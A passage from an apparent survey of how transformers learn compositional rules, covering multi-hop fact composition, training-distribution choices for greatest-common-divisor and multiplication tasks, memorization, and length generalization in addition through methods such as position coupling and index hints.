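Longer chains also need more layers and more data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions with two to four steps. The required number of layers grew linearly with the number of steps, and the required amount of training data grew exponentially.

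### Which step fails

Wang and colleagues' hardest test joined two isolated facts, so it could not show which step went wrong. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the steps separately. Their models eventually learned to answer questions in which an isolated fact came first and a composed fact second, but never those in which the isolated fact came second. In another run, they kept certain facts out of the second step only. The model failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts there, even though it had practised using them in the first step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same asymmetry.

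Much of this happens because these transformers process text from left to right, so "Bob's mother" produces the same internal state whether the question ends there or continues with "boss". Simple questions therefore train the first step directly, but they don't train the upper layers to start from a bridge. Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first facts illusory because it depends on this overlap. That seems too harsh, since the answers are right, but the success was fragile, appearing when 20% of the facts were isolated but not when 50% or 70% were.

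### What changes the failure

One remedy is to run the same layers twice. When Zhang and colleagues did this, accuracy reached 97% on questions with an isolated second fact and 84% on questions with two isolated facts. With a Llama-style design, the figures were 83% and 54%.

Reusing layers does not always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a stricter split. They divided the entities into two separate groups and included two-hop training questions about only one. An ordinary transformer and a looped one, which runs the same layers twice, both scored at most 1.2% on two-hop questions about the other group. The training data had only two two-hop questions per composed fact, compared with 7.2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and Zhang and Chen note that looped models can succeed with many more.

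They then built looped models that pass the predicted bridge to the second run as an ordinary input token. Two of the three versions reached almost 100% when the training loss counted only the answer. When the loss counted every token, as it normally does for language models, one of these two versions failed completely and the other peaked at 78% on average before declining. The usual practice of counting only the answer in the loss can therefore make a held-out test look easier than it would be in ordinary language-model training.

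Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the data for an ordinary transformer. They repeated every fact with a filler token in front, so that "Alice, boss" also appeared as "filler, Alice, boss". The padded version is as long as "Bob, mother, boss", and it puts the fact about Alice's boss where the second step of a two-hop question needs it. On a graph of 200 entities, accuracy on questions with two isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%.

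Coverage is a good explanation. For composed facts, "filler, Alice" and "Bob, mother" now give the same answers in the same contexts during training, so the two are interchangeable. The model can then reach an isolated fact about Alice by swapping one for the other. If so, the repeated format should fail when it includes only isolated facts, because nothing in training would show that the two are interchangeable. Venuto and Venuto tested this, and the model did fail. It partially succeeded when only some isolated facts had the new format, and failed entirely without two-hop training questions, which also fits the explanation. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training stopped.

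A model that has learned the rule should also be able to use facts it learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models with shared layers that could already combine isolated facts and taught them 2,000 new ones. When a new fact supplied the first step, the models could often find the bridge and complete the second step immediately. When it supplied the second step, they found the bridge but not the answer. Sharing layers had helped with the original isolated facts but had not produced a procedure that worked on every new fact.

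He and colleagues also produced a model whose accuracy rose late, as usual, but whose internal states did not reveal the bridge. This alone is weak evidence that the model used another method, because the bridge may be present in a form that does not translate into a token. The model's failure to combine new facts with old ones is stronger evidence.

### Module coverage as a continuous measure

So far, a part has either appeared in a role or not. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measured the difference by degree. Their models applied sequences of functions to strings, such as sorting the letters and then shifting each one forward in the alphabet. For each position in the sequence, they compared how often each function occurred there in training and in testing:

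D = Σ p(test) × log[p(test) / p(train)]

The sum runs over the functions, and the final measure is the average over positions. With only two functions, D is 0 if each fills the first position half the time in both training and testing. If sorting comes first in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences, D is about 1.76 (with natural logarithms). D grows without limit as a function that the test uses in a position becomes rarer there during training. Pruthi and colleagues calculated a similar measure for adjacent pairs of functions. Accuracy fell steadily as the position measure grew, even for models that wrote out every intermediate result.

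They also found that a held-out sequence of operations can compute the same function as one in training. For example, sorting a string does not change its most frequent letter, so sorting the string and then taking that letter gives the same result as taking the letter and then sorting. For models that output only the final result, accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training went from none to all.

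When the functions were random one-to-one letter substitutions, with no equivalent sequences, these models scored zero. The answers could often be worked out from the training sequences, unlike the missing entries in Chang and colleagues' random tables. Call four of the substitutions A, B, C and D. "A then B" gives the same result as doing "A then C", undoing "D then C", and then doing "D then B", so three training sequences determine a fourth. The models did not find this solution, although models that wrote out the intermediate results did almost perfectly on the same kind of split.

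### Is success inside coverage only pattern matching?

Coverage is a property of the training data. A model that had learned the rule would also answer every question inside coverage, so success there cannot show that a model is only matching patterns. Showing that requires the model to fail on questions that lie outside coverage but whose answers the training data determine.

Ordinary transformers fail in this way on two-hop questions. Wang and colleagues' training data contained many cases where a description and a name led to the same answer, such as "Bob's mother's boss" and "Alice's boss". A person would soon replace "Bob's mother" with "Alice" in any question, but the models did not do so when the second fact was isolated. By the definitions used earlier, they had learned a heuristic that works only if the second fact has served as a second step in training.

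The claim is too strong for transformers in general. Wang and colleagues' ordinary transformer compared isolated ages correctly even though no training comparison had used them, so swaps between comparisons could not have produced the answers. Models with shared layers also answered some two-hop questions outside coverage. Chang and colleagues allow for this by listing two other ways to generalize: using a general property of a function, such as that the order of its inputs does not matter, and reusing one operation in several places.

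"Only" also understates what the models do inside coverage. Zhang and colleagues replaced a model's internal state for a bridge with the state from a different description of the same entity. This usually made the answer wrong early in training but usually left it correct later, and the change coincided with the rise in accuracy on unseen questions. The models had therefore learned to represent the bridge in a common form and to use it in the next step, which is a large part of what the rule requires.

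## Setting how often each example and each case appears

After choosing which cases to hold out, the experimenter has to decide how often the remaining ones appear. This involves three quantities: the number of distinct examples, the number of times the model sees each one, and the share of examples that belong to each type of case. Multiplying them gives the number of times the model practices a type of case:

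practice = distinct examples × average repetitions × share

Suppose a model trains on 600 million examples in total, and one type of case makes up 61 in every million, or about 36,600 examples. If all the examples are distinct, the model trains on 36,600 different instances of that case once each. If there are only 25 million distinct examples, each repeated 24 times, it trains on about 1,500 instances 24 times each. The case makes up the same share of training either way, but the second model is much more likely to memorize the answers.

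### Greatest common divisors

The figure of 61 per million comes from the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest whole number that divides both. For 160 and 120, it is 40. Two large random numbers are both multiples of k with probability 1/k². Once divided by k, they have no further factor in common with probability 6/π², or about 0.61. The chance that the greatest common divisor is k is therefore:

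P(k) = 6/(π²k²)

The divisor is 1 for 60.8% of pairs, 2 for 15.2%, and 100 for about 61 pairs per million.

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers from scratch on random pairs of numbers up to a million, written in various bases. He tested them on random pairs and on a balanced set with about 1,000 pairs for each greatest common divisor from 1 to 100. In base 30, the best model got 94.7% of random pairs right but correctly predicted only 27 of the 100 divisors. In base 10, the figures were 84.7% and 13. In base 211, the model answered 1 for almost every pair and still scored 61.3% on random pairs.

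The models had learned a heuristic. In base 10, the last few digits show whether a number is divisible by 2, by 5 or by small powers of them. The model answered with the largest divisor it had learned that divides both numbers, so it gave 5 for pairs with divisor 15 and 1 for pairs with divisor 7. The frequencies alone predict how well this works. A base-30 model that knows every divisor built from 2, 3 and 5 should score 6/π² × 4/3 × 9/8 × 25/24 = 95.0% on random pairs, where each fraction adds up the contributions of all powers of one prime. For base 10, the same calculation without the factor for 3 gives 84.4%, very close to the actual score. (The formula in Charton's appendix gives 88.6%, which fits less well.)

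Frequency also determines the answer when a model cannot tell cases apart. The base-10 model gives the same answer for all pairs whose greatest common divisor is not a multiple of 2 or 5. It answers 1, because that is the greatest common divisor of 84% of these pairs.

Charton then changed the training distribution and kept the tests the same. He first drew the numbers log-uniformly, which makes one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers are below 100 in 11% of these pairs, compared with about one pair in 100 million under uniform sampling. He also drew the divisors log-uniformly, with probability proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². This raises the share of examples with divisor 100 from 61 to about 1,900 per million.

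| Training numbers | Training divisors | Divisors learned, base 10 | Divisors learned, best base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural | 13 | 38 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 14 | 62 |
| Log-uniform | Natural | 48 | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 91 |

Small numbers helped even though almost all the test numbers were large. Charton's explanation, that the model memorizes easy cases and builds on them, is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. Making large divisors more common also makes small ones rarer. In base 2, the model trained on log-uniform numbers and divisors never learned to answer 1. It scored 16.5% on random pairs, compared with 94.4% for the model trained on log-uniform numbers alone.

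The models learned divisors in sudden steps, much like a sieve. When a base-2 model that knows 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 learns to recognize multiples of 3, each of these six groups splits in two, which adds 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. The models mostly learned new primes in increasing order. Euclid's algorithm, the standard procedure, needs no list of primes, because it repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Charton expects a model to learn every divisor eventually, but if each new prime requires its own examples, there will always be primes the model hasn't learned. Even the models that learned 91 divisors failed on all nine primes from 59 to 97.

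### Making rare cases more common

A model can fail on rare cases even when they look easy. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes a model that learned to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9999. It sorted new examples from the same distribution perfectly. But on sets with one number of each length from one to four digits, its accuracy at comparing lengths stayed below 10% throughout training. Only about 17 in a million random sets look like this, so neither the training data nor an ordinary test would contain many. The model also did poorly on numbers close to each other, and the researchers switched to a training set balanced for both closeness and length.

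In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers with 4.8 million weights on a million products of two four-digit numbers. They skewed the data so that every carry count from zero to seven was well represented. With a space between digits, three models got 89%, 80% and 78% of held-out problems right. The single model trained without spaces got 1%. Both formats used the skewed data, so the experiment is evidence that the spaces help, but it doesn't show the effect of the skew. Measuring that would take a run with spaces and uniform sampling.

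They justify the skew by saying that problems with many carries are rare under uniform sampling, but such problems seem to be common by their definition of the carry count, which is the number of columns that receive a carry. The product of two random digits averages about 20, and each middle column adds two to four such products, so it nearly always passes on a carry. About a third of random problems have all seven carries, and very few have none. The skew therefore mainly adds easy problems, as Charton's small numbers did.

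The best model seems to compute carries. At the space before each answer digit, its internal states formed a ring ordered by the size of the incoming carry. Satariyan and colleagues took problems in which a middle column received a carry of 10 and replaced the state with the one from problems where the carry was 5. Doing this after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. They had matched the problems on the sum of the products in that column, so the state may hold either the carry or the column's total including the carry.

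### Repeating the same examples

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. They used three tasks: finding the greatest common divisor of numbers sampled uniformly and written in base 1000; multiplying two numbers up to a million and giving the remainder after division by 67; and finding the eigenvalues of a 10-by-10 matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space. On eigenvalues, 4 of the 30 models trained on repeated examples reached 99% accuracy, while the 5 trained on fresh examples stayed close to 0%. The table shows the results for divisors and multiplication.

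| Distinct examples | Divisors learned, after about 1 billion examples | Models reaching 99% on multiplication, after 600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | about 38 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 62 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 60 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 37 | 0 of 30 |
| All fresh | 27 | 0 of 30 |

With too few distinct examples, the models overfitted, as their loss on the training data kept falling while their loss on test data rose. With too many, they learned slowly or not at all. The multiplication models trained on fresh examples always answered 0, the most common remainder, which is right about 3% of the time. An experimenter who used only fresh data to rule out memorization might have concluded that this transformer cannot learn the task. But 5 of 19 models learned it when trained on 100 million distinct examples in a longer run of 2 billion examples, counting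 repeats.

Charton and Kempe also combined repeated and fresh examples, a method they call two-set training. They picked 50,000 pairs at random, drew a quarter of all training examples from this small set, and generated the rest afresh. Over 600 million examples, the model saw each repeated pair about 3,000 times, or once every 200,000 examples. Models trained this way learned 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for models trained only on fresh pairs. In multiplication, 58% of models reached 99% accuracy with two-set training, while none did with only fresh pairs.

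Since the repeated pairs were a random sample, the share of each type of case stayed about the same, so the gain came from repetition. Choosing the repeated pairs by hand made little difference. Models learned 73 divisors with the best hand-picked set, which used log-uniform numbers and divisors, and 69 with the best random set. The models failed to learn when each batch contained only repeated or only fresh examples.

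Seeing a random example again can help a model learn a rule. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) traces this puzzling effect to chance imbalances in small samples. In one task, a small network receives 20 values of plus or minus one and must output the product of six of them, without being told which six. It solved the task in 1,500 steps when trained on 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps when trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs, and each of those steps took 64 times as much computation. Every step used the whole dataset, so after the same number of steps the network had seen each of its examples equally often in both cases. The difference must come from the size of the dataset.

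According to Liu and colleagues, the imbalances in a small sample push the weights in a consistent direction, while in a large sample they nearly cancel out. This makes the second layer grow early, which leads to larger corrections to the first layer, which has to find the six relevant inputs. If this is right, a small sample should help even when its labels are wrong, and starting on a small set with random labels did give a similar speedup. The advantage of small datasets also shrank, and in some cases vanished, when the researchers tuned the initial size or the learning rate of each layer separately. They found similar effects in transformers. A model that fails on fresh data may therefore need different training settings, and its failure is weak evidence that its architecture can't learn the task.

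### A middle range of dataset sizes

Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, asked whether more data always speeds up learning once there is enough to generalize. Their main task comes from comparing DNA sequences. Given two five-letter strings, the model fills in a table of 36 scores. Each score inside the table is the highest of three options: the score diagonally before it, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't; the score above, minus 5; and the score to the left, minus 5. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

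One experiment varied the training set from 200 to 100,000 examples and measured how many training steps models needed to reach a given accuracy on new examples. They needed the fewest steps at an intermediate size. With larger datasets, accuracy on training and new examples rose together, but more slowly. The averages leave out runs that never reached the target accuracy, so some dataset sizes may look better than they are. Learning three-digit multiplication did not slow down with up to 500,000 examples, but learning a version with written-out intermediate steps did.

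To compare learning the rule with memorizing, they added four random binary digits to the end of each table. These digits stayed the same throughout training, but no rule could predict them. With small datasets, the models fitted the tables and the random digits at about the same pace. With larger ones, they got the whole table right before the four random digits. Early in training, the gap between training accuracy on the tables and on the random digits was close to the accuracy on new tables. This suggests the models were using a partly learned rule and memorized answers at the same time.

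To explain part of the slowdown, So and colleagues use a simpler task called Rule 90. In a circular row of 20 binary cells, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, and 0 otherwise. In random rows, one neighbor alone doesn't help predict the result, so a model has to combine both to do better than guessing. In a small sample, one neighbor will by chance be slightly correlated with the result, which may give the model a place to start. These chance correlations weaken as the dataset grows.

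They tested this by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones. In a row with 14 ones, a cell becomes 1 with probability 32% if its left neighbor is 1 and 74% if that neighbor is 0, so looking at a single neighbor now partly works as a shortcut. With larger datasets, models trained on such rows learned the full rule faster, reaching 98% accuracy on ordinary random rows in far fewer steps.

They also compared 2,000 random rows with 2,000 rows balanced so that a single neighbor gave no information about the first update. The models took longer on average to fit the balanced set. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only training accuracy, and the balancing changed other properties of the rows. The finding also doesn't fit easily with the results of Liu and colleagues, who removed this kind of single-input clue from their small datasets and still saw a speedup. Both effects may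 occur, in different proportions for different tasks.

### How fast models memorize

A model may memorize an example after seeing it only a few times. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured how many times a model must see an example to memorize it. They generated 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits, so there was no rule to learn, and gave each one a rank. They then drew sequences for training with probability proportional to 1/rank, a form of Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words occur in text. The most common sequence made up about 8% of the training data, and the thousandth most common about 0.008%.

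The models stored about 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, less than the 1.6 bits that Johnston and colleagues found for simple questions about invented people. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations to reach this threshold. In 12-layer models, the number of presentations fell roughly as frequency rank to the power −0.7, so a sequence ten times as rare needed about a fifth as many. It still took about twice as many training steps, because its presentations were further apart.

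The likely reason is that rare sequences appear later on average, after the model has become better at memorizing. To test this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones after 40,000 steps. Accuracy dropped to chance but then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million weights, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The number of repetitions is therefore not a reliable measure of what a model has memorized, especially late in training.

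### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Many real tasks require both learning a rule and memorizing exceptions. In English, "jumped" follows the past-tense rule, but "went" has to be memorized. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) works out mathematically when a model can do both.

In their model, each input x is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden list w of the same length defines the rule. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows the rule:

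y = sign(w·x)

With probability ε, a coin toss decides an example's label, making the example a "fact" that the learner can only memorize. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. Farné and colleagues measure how often the trained model breaks the rule on new inputs and how often it gets the random labels in its training data wrong.

A linear model, which has only one weight per input number, cannot do well on both. If its weights match w, it gets half the random labels wrong. Larger models can do better. Farné and colleagues study kernel methods, which answer by adding up contributions from all the training examples, weighted by how similar each one is to the new input. For their purposes, the similarity can be written as:

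K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If each input has 10,000 numbers, ρ is typically about 0.01 in magnitude for unrelated inputs, and ρ² is about 0.0001. The first term combines the influence of all the examples on the answer to a new input, which is how the model learns the rule. The second term is negligible unless the input is a training example, in which case it can override the rule. The model can therefore store an exception with little effect on its other answers.

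Their main result is that any such model with b above zero can store every fact and still get better at the rule as the data grow. When training minimizes the squared error, there is even an ideal balance between the two terms:

a/b = 1 / (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

At this ratio, which is about 1.06 for ε = 0.1, the model recalls every fact and breaks the rule as rarely as this training method allows. With about 2.2 training examples per input number, it breaks the rule on 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. The gap widens with more data, because quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the model's error but cuts the best possible learner's error to a quarter.

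This theory covers models with fixed similarity measures, whereas transformers learn their own. Farné and colleagues also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs on data that included 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. A four-layer network recalled all 1,228 labels at the setting that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs. The closest evidence for transformers comes from So and colleagues, whose models learned to fill in tables while also memorizing random digits. A model that reproduces its training data, including the exceptions, may therefore still have learned the rule, so an experimenter has to measure memorization and rule learning separately.

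### Choosing a distribution

A good first step is to calculate how often random sampling would produce each case on which the rival procedures disagree. A carry passes through a 9 in 9.0% of random three-digit sums, so 10,000 examples contain about 900 such sums, and probably no more need to be added. For the sorting task, most training sets of that size would contain no group of four numbers that all differ in length.

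When an important case is too rare, moderate oversampling seems safer than making all cases equally common. Charton's log-uniform distribution made large divisors about 30 times as common but kept 1 the most frequent. A flatter distribution, proportional to 1/√k, did slightly better, with up to 92 divisors learned. The best proportions may also change during training. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked when language models learn individual tokens in ordinary text. They then gave more weight to passages whose tokens the model was likely to learn in a chosen stage of training, and the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

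The experimenter should change one quantity at a time. Changing the shares while also adding distinct examples would make it unclear which change mattered. Each setting also needs many runs with different seeds. At 50 million distinct examples, 7 of Charton and Kempe's 25 multiplication models learned the task almost perfectly, so a single run would probably have suggested that the setting doesn't work.

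Fully balanced training data can give misleading results. Balancing one property usually unbalances another. For example, multiplication problems without carries need small digits, so oversampling them fills the training data with zeros and ones. Balance can also remove the pattern that leads a model to the right answer. Charton trained a base-10 model on pairs of numbers whose greatest common divisors, from 1 to 100, were all equally common. The model still treated pairs with divisors such as 1, 3, 7 and 19 alike, but 1 was no longer the most common answer among them. After one round of training it answered 1 for all of them, after the next mostly 11 or 19, and after the next 73. Over those three rounds, its accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4%, while the number of divisors it got right barely changed.

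A balanced test can also make a model look better than it is. In base 1000, a model trained on equally common divisors eventually got 95 of the 100 divisors right, more than any log-uniform model. But it was worst on the smallest divisors, with 43% of pairs correct for divisor 1, 74% for 2 and 85% for 3. These three make up about 83% of random pairs, so its accuracy on random pairs could not have been much above 60%. The base-30 model trained on uniform numbers got 94.7% of random pairs right but only 27 of the 100 divisors, so either test alone would have made one of these two models look close to having the rule.

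## Testing arithmetic beyond the training range

Charton tested his models on numbers from the same range as the training numbers. An experimenter can rule out more alternatives to the general rule by training on short numbers and testing on longer ones. A model can't solve a 20-digit addition problem by matching it to a similar short one, or by using a fixed list of carry checks that covers only three digits.

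Success on numbers longer than those in training is good evidence that a model has learned a rule, but failure is hard to interpret. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that models with 50 million to 3 billion weights, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers. Those models may not have learned to add, or they may have been able to add any two digits and a carry but unable to find the right two digits in a longer line of text.

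### Adding a column and finding it

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, divide addition into finding the two digits of each column and adding them. Adding a column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases, and short sums contain all of them many times. Finding the digits changes with length, because the two digits of a column are n+1 tokens apart when both numbers have n digits. That is 11 tokens for ten-digit numbers and 101 for hundred-digit numbers.

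The errors in these experiments suggest that locating the right digits is harder than adding them. Models trained on problems with up to 10 digits often added the wrong digits together in 11-digit problems, using ones next to the correct digits. The researchers rewrote the problems to put the two digits of each column side by side, but this only moved the mistakes to neighboring positions in the answer. Errors were about as common with a carry as without one.

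A longer input contains both positions and distances between tokens that did not appear in training. Unfamiliar positions cannot be the only reason models fail on such inputs. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated the two effects by keeping every input at 256 tokens. Their models had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was between 15 and 25 tokens in training. Accuracy fell at other delays, although every position had appeared in training. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, found something similar for addition. They started the position numbers at a random value in each training example so that the model was trained on all of them, but it still failed on longer sums.

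### Digit order, padding, tokens and positions

Four choices about format have a large effect on whether a model can add longer numbers.

Digit order affects how hard addition is for a model. To write the answer to 653+49 from left to right, as 702, the model has to predict the carries before it writes the 7. If it writes the digits in reverse, as 207, each digit depends only on its own column and the incoming carry. The model can work out that carry from the previous column alone, however many 9s the carry crosses. In this example, the tens digits 5 and 4 sum to 9 but the answer digit is 0, so a carry must have come in and another must go out. Zhou and colleagues got better results with reversed digits for every positional encoding they tried.

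Padding adds zeros so that both numbers have the same length and the length of the answer is predictable, as in 653+049=0702. Cho and colleagues' one-layer models generalized almost perfectly when the numbers were padded and at least the answer was reversed. Their six-layer models did slightly worse than the one-layer models in this format, but better when the numbers were neither padded nor reversed.

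Most of these experiments use one token per digit. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the place value of the first token depends on how many digits follow. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned the two numbers they were adding, they were most often off by three places. Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, were usually off by one. But the models with single-digit tokens made more alignment errors overall, so grouping digits may also have advantages.

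A positional encoding gives the transformer information about where each token stands. The simplest kind learns a separate vector for each position, so positions beyond the training length have untrained vectors. Other kinds use the distance between tokens. Zhou and colleagues had most success with one called FIRE, which adjusts the attention from a token at position i to another token d places earlier by:

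f( log(cd + 1) / log(c × max(L, i) + 1) )

Here c and L are learned numbers and f is a small learned network. Since d is never larger than i, the ratio passed to f stays between 0 and 1 at any length. Zhou and colleagues combined FIRE with positions drawn at random from a larger range.

*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) gives tokens random ascending positions between 0 and 1 during training and evenly spaced positions in the same range during testing. With this method, a model copied sequences twice as long as its training sequences with about 80% accuracy. Addition was not among the tasks that improved most, possibly because the method keeps positions in a familiar range but does not show which digits belong to the same column.

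### Aligned labels on one sum

Position coupling, the method of Cho and colleagues, does show this. It gives the same label to all digits with the same place value. For 653+49, padded and with the answer reversed, the labels might be:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
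| Coupled label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the model has written 2 and 0 and must next write the digit 7. Its current token is the 0, which has label 7. The digits it has to add have the label one lower, so it attends to the 6 and 0 with label 6. To work out the carry, it attends to the three tokens with label 7, which are 5, 4 and 0. These show that the tens column carried, so the answer is 6+0+1=7. Cho and colleagues found two attention patterns in a trained one-layer model that closely match these two steps.

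With ordinary positions, the model would have to look back 9 tokens for the 6 and 5 tokens for the 0, but 7 and 3 tokens for the tens digits. In a sum of hundred-digit numbers, the hundreds digits are 106 and 5 tokens back, and the leading digits are 300 and 199 tokens back. With coupled labels, the model can search for the digits in the same way for every column and every length.

The labels start from a random number in each training example, so training covers all labels up to a chosen maximum. That maximum also limits the length of the test numbers. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method, Abacus embeddings, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They reversed all the numbers and counted each digit's place from the start of its number, so every units digit has the same label, and they needed no padding.

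Zhou and colleagues add index hints to the text, which are letters that label each digit's position. For example, 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The model can then find the digits to add by looking for earlier letters that match the one it has just written. The hints roughly double the length of the text, and the model has to produce the letters as well as the digits.

### Results on longer sums

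Zhou and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of numbers with 1 to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got over 98% of 100-digit sums right. All ten runs had near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy within the training range, so those measures could not have identified the runs that succeeded beyond it. According to McLeish and colleagues, results on longer numbers ranged from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training data, could make a large difference. The best run's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a typical run learns.

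Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, more than 90% of these models' wrong answers on hundred-digit sums had a single wrong digit. The models seem to have learned a rule and made occasional errors applying it. An accuracy of 98% on hundred-digit sums corresponds to about one wrong digit in 5,000.

Training on longer numbers helped a great deal. Models trained on numbers of up to 10 digits got no further than 10 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 25, those trained on up to 30 reached 45, and those trained on up to 40 reached 100. Enlarging the model to 268 million weights did not consistently improve results. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also supports using longer examples, with a theoretical result that lengthening training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

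With Abacus embeddings, models could be trained on shorter numbers. McLeish and colleagues trained transformers on numbers of up to 20 digits for one day on a single graphics processor. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer averaged 92.9% accuracy over three runs, and a version that ran some layers repeatedly and received the input again along the way averaged 99.1%.

With position coupling, one-layer models trained on 1- to 30-digit sums had a median accuracy above 95% on 200-digit sums over eight runs. But Cho and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its loss on separate 200-digit sums. Choosing versions using only sums within the training range might have led to worse results.

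*Neural Isomorphic Fields* (2026) gave a four-layer transformer direct access to the digits of the column it was working on. After training on up to 12 digits, the model correctly solved 98.0% of 16-digit and 92.5% of 20-digit problems in a mix of addition and subtraction.

Other methods leave the positions unlabelled but include longer inputs in training. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) trained models on short reversed additions and longer examples of related tasks, such as subtraction. The models could then often add numbers of the same length as those in the related task. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) first trained a model on reversed sums with 1 to 16 digits. The model then answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and moved on to the next length. After 84 rounds, it was near-perfect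 at 100 digits. If it had relied on a heuristic that became less accurate as sums got longer, its wrong answers would probably have accumulated in the training data.

In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a model to imitate every step that an expert program took to solve 225 sums of at most three digits. The model moves over a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and is not a transformer. The researchers found no errors on numbers with up to 2,450 digits, where their hardware ran out of memory.

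At each length, they tested only ten random pairs of numbers, but they also tested all 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, which they had found to be the hardest. These structured tests matter because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, could handle random binary numbers with 2,000 digits but failed on some highly regular ones with only a few digits.

| Work | Help beyond ordinary sums | Training digits | Test digits | Accuracy |
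|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Index hints, reversed digits | 1–40 | 100 | Over 98%, best of ten runs |
| McLeish and colleagues | Aligned labels, reversed digits | Up to 20 | Up to 100 | 99.1%, mean of three runs |
| Cho and colleagues | Aligned labels, padding, reversed answer | 1–30 | 200 | Over 95%, median of eight runs |
| *Neural Isomorphic Fields* | Direct access to each column | Up to 12 | 20 | 92.5% |
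| *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* | Reversed digits, training on its own longer answers | 1–16 at first | 100 | Near-perfect |
| Papazov and colleagues | Every step of the procedure | Up to 3 | 2,450 | No errors found |

### The order in which models learn the digits

People add from the units upwards because carries move in that direction. A model that learned the same procedure would master the units digit first. *Shattered Compositionality* tested this with a transformer of about 10 million parameters, trained on sums of four numbers below 1,000. The model learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. Reversing the answer's digits slowed learning and did not change this order, although reversed digits had helped Zhou and colleagues' models with longer numbers. The order was the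 same with other random seeds, in larger models and in sums of two numbers.

This is probably because the leading digit is the only one a model can partly predict from a single input digit. If one units digit is 7 and the other is unknown, the units digit of the sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. But if the model can infer that the column produced a carry, the other digit must be at least 3, so the units digit of the sum is between 0 and 6. The higher digits of the answer contain information about carries, and learning them seems to make the lower digits easier to learn.

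The researchers tested this by leaving all the answers correct but removing the thousands digit from the training loss. The error on the other three digits stayed near 90%, which is chance, for 800,000 steps, even though the answers were reversed and the model wrote those digits before the thousands digit. Replacing the units digit with random digits did not stop the model from learning the higher digits. The dependence is weaker in the ordinary format, where the model still learned the lower digits when the hundreds digit was randomized, but took about five times as long.

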